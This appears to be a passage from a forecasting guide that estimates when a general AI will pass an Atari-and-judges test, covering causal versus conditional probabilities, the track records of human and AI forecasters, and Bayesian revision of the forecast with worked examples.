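- P(Y) is the ordinary chance of an outcome Y.
- P(Y | X) is the chance of Y in those futures where X happens.
- P(Y | do(X)) is the chance of Y if somebody makes X happen and changes nothing else.

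The Atari test shows how the last two can differ. A laboratory would rarely announce a run if its private trials had gone badly. Suppose the chance that a laboratory announces a run by the end of 2027 is 30% if it has a capable system and 5% if it doesn't. If the chance that a capable system exists was 85% before the announcement, the announcement raises it to 0.255 / (0.255 + 0.0075), or 97%. The chance of an accepted pass is then 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 70%.

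If a rich enthusiast instead paid a laboratory to run the test without knowing how good its models were, the chance would be 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.8, or the 61% calculated earlier. The announcement adds nine points because it is evidence that the models are good, and paying for a run provides no such evidence. Someone deciding whether to fund a run should therefore use 61% rather than the 70% that applies to someone who sees the announcement in the news.

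A forecaster can get closer to a causal estimate by comparing futures that differ in X but are otherwise alike. For this question, that would mean comparing worlds with equally good models, with and without a run. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts suggested AI forecasters could do this for many background variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person but manageable for software. It is hard to know which variables to include, and nobody has shown how well the method works on real events.

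History runs only once, so researchers can't check a forecast of what would have happened under different conditions. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations compete. They copied a saved game, made one change, such as switching a civilization to a republic, and let both versions continue. Researchers can then score causal forecasts against what happened in each version.

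In a pilot by Lee and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.360 on those about the game with the new republic. The second score is worse than one would get by always answering 50%. With a dummy condition that changed nothing, the model scored 0.165, so the conditional wording alone didn't make its forecasts worse. Lee and colleagues describe these interventions as a demonstration, too small to settle how good the models are. Results from a game with fixed rules may also not carry over to forecasts about AI companies.

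### How well people have forecast AI progress

Experienced forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast AI improves on tests. The 2022 tournament included 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. On four measures of AI progress that have since resolved, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The biggest miss was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance. Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament also underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power.

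The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' forecasts on the tournament's 38 resolved questions, which covered AI and other subjects, with two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Individual participants beat neither method, and even the group's median forecast didn't beat extending the trend. These results support basing the capability estimate on trends and adjusting it only for a specific reason.

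People who follow AI closely have done better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed forecasts from 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter and its social-media posts. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They were also close on a set of machine-learning research problems. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annual revenue, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

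They also predicted 62% on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark where the best score reached 82%. Many had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. The result is a reason not to be too pessimistic about the second step, but a weak one, because Cybench was a standard benchmark, while companies would have to make a special effort to test their models on an old Atari game.

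The tournament is less useful for forecasts about 2030. Participants who were more accurate on the short-range questions held no consistent view on long-range risks, so we can't use short-range accuracy to decide whose distant forecasts to trust.

### AI forecasters

An AI forecaster is usually a language model with software that searches for evidence, handles parts of the question separately and often combines several models' answers. On questions that resolve within months, the best AI forecasters are now close in accuracy to the best human forecasters.

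Metaculus compared a team of ten bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions in spring 2026. The bots' average head-to-head score, where zero means equal accuracy, was −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals still won on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. On 5 September a bot won the four-month Metaculus Cup. Its developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to the Hindustan Times.

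The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July, using the institute's own set of forecasting questions. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate how they would do now, which it acknowledges weakens the claim. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects strongly to this 2024 baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

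AI forecasters may add little to the crowd's forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, looked at the ForecastBench questions that come from prediction markets and similar sites, where forecasters receive the current market price. Of the forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it. The superforecasters' median didn't clearly beat it either. An AI forecaster that reads the Metaculus page may therefore return something close to the Metaculus median, and averaging the two would then count the crowd twice.

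#### What carries over to this question

The results from 2026 mostly concern questions that resolve within months, while half the probability in this forecast lies after early 2028. In the Freeciv games, the models' average Brier score worsened from 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead. Lee and colleagues also cite an analysis of forecasts for civilizations' treasuries, in which about half of the outcomes at the longest ranges fell below the model's 10th percentile. If AI forecasters are as overconfident about real events, their quartiles for this question will be too close together.

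AI forecasters may be particularly bad at predicting AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's examples of recent misses include a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved mathematics problems, during the year. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't fix this, because it just raises all its AI estimates without working out the consequences. AI forecasters also did badly on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, though newer models have probably improved.

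The instructions given to a bot also affect its forecast. In its standard prompt for yes-or-no questions, Metaculus tells its own bots that the criteria "have not yet been satisfied" and that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. Both statements are sensible on a typical question, but on this one the first may already be false, and the second favours a late date in a fast-moving field.

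AI forecasters often run on the same language models and read the same websites, so two that agree don't provide two independent opinions. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, adds that these forecasters sometimes misapply probability and are too confident in their reasoning. A person should at least check that the quartiles are in order and that the separate estimates multiply to the stated result.

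AI forecasters are more useful here for research and for shorter questions. One can search every week, in several languages, for new attempts at the game for a few dollars. It can also estimate the chance that somebody will publish a general model's run before April, a short enough period that AI forecasters have good records. A person can then use that estimate in the longer calculation.

### Revising the forecast

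It is easy to read any news as support for a view one already holds. Deciding in advance what would count as evidence makes this harder:

1. List a few signals that could appear by a set date.
2. For each, estimate how likely it is if an accepted pass comes by the end of 2027, and how likely if not.
3. Calculate the new forecast for both cases, with and without the signal.
4. On the set date, record what happened and make the change.

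The table does this for the illustrative 34%, with each signal considered alone.

| Signal by the end of March 2027 | Chance if a pass comes by the end of 2027 | Chance if not | Forecast if it appears | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general model explores at least 18 rooms within 100 hours | 40% | 10% | 67% | 26% |
| A careful attempt with a current model ends in the first few rooms | 10% | 20% | 20% | 37% |
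| A current model fools informed judges for 25 minutes | 30% | 20% | 44% | 31% |
| A specialised program learns the game in under 30 minutes | 6% | 5% | 38% | 34% |
| An AI company signs a large computing contract | 95% | 95% | 34% | 34% |

If a specialised program settled the 30-minute question on Metaculus, this forecast would barely change, even though the news would look dramatic. A new computing contract wouldn't change it at all, because one will almost certainly appear either way.

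#### A published *Montezuma's Revenge* result

Suppose that in March somebody publishes a run in which a general model, using only the screen and standard controls, explores at least 18 of the 24 rooms within the limit. Bayes' rule compares how well each possibility predicted this:

P(pass | result) = (0.34 × 0.4) / (0.34 × 0.4 + 0.66 × 0.1) = 0.136 / 0.202 = 67%

The result was four times as likely if a pass was coming in 2027 as if one wasn't, so it multiplies the odds of a pass by four, from about 2 to 1 against to 2 to 1 in favour, or a probability of 67%. If the panel hasn't accepted a pass by the end of March 2027 and the 67% is spread evenly over the rest of that year, the median date for an accepted pass moves from September 2028 to late October 2027.

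If no such result appears, the forecast falls to 26%. The chance of seeing the result was about 20%, and 0.2 × 67% + 0.8 × 26% is about 34%. The two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the present one, or the forecaster would already have a reason to change it. The 26% already accounts for three months without an accepted pass, so removing those months separately would count them twice.

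It is better to use a report of all 24 rooms directly in the three steps. If there is a 90% chance that the run followed the rules and the same system can pass the other tests, and an 80% chance that the panel agrees, the forecast becomes at least 72%. The forecaster should check the methods for forbidden shortcuts before changing the forecast.

A forecaster shouldn't multiply the odds by four again after a second report on the same model, because once one team has succeeded, another team is likely to succeed with that model whether or not the panel will accept a pass. Ten news articles about one run also justify only one update.

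#### Checking old revisions

Old copies of the Metaculus page are good practice for revising a forecast. On 30 December 2024, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) showed a median of 14 October 2026, with quartiles at 1 September 2025 and 8 May 2029. By 18 July 2025, the median had moved more than six months later, to 2 May 2027, which looks like a loss of confidence.

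Removing the months that passed between the two readings from the December forecast moves its median to about June 2027, so the passage of time explains the whole delay. A forecaster who had recorded this expected shift in December wouldn't have looked for bad news as the cause.

A forecaster can check their own record the same way. If nearly all revisions over a year moved the date in one direction, after allowing for the passage of time, the revisions were probably too small. If the forecast kept jumping and returning, they were probably too large. The main question will resolve only once, perhaps not for years, so most feedback has to come from the signals. That is a good reason to choose some that will be settled within a few months.
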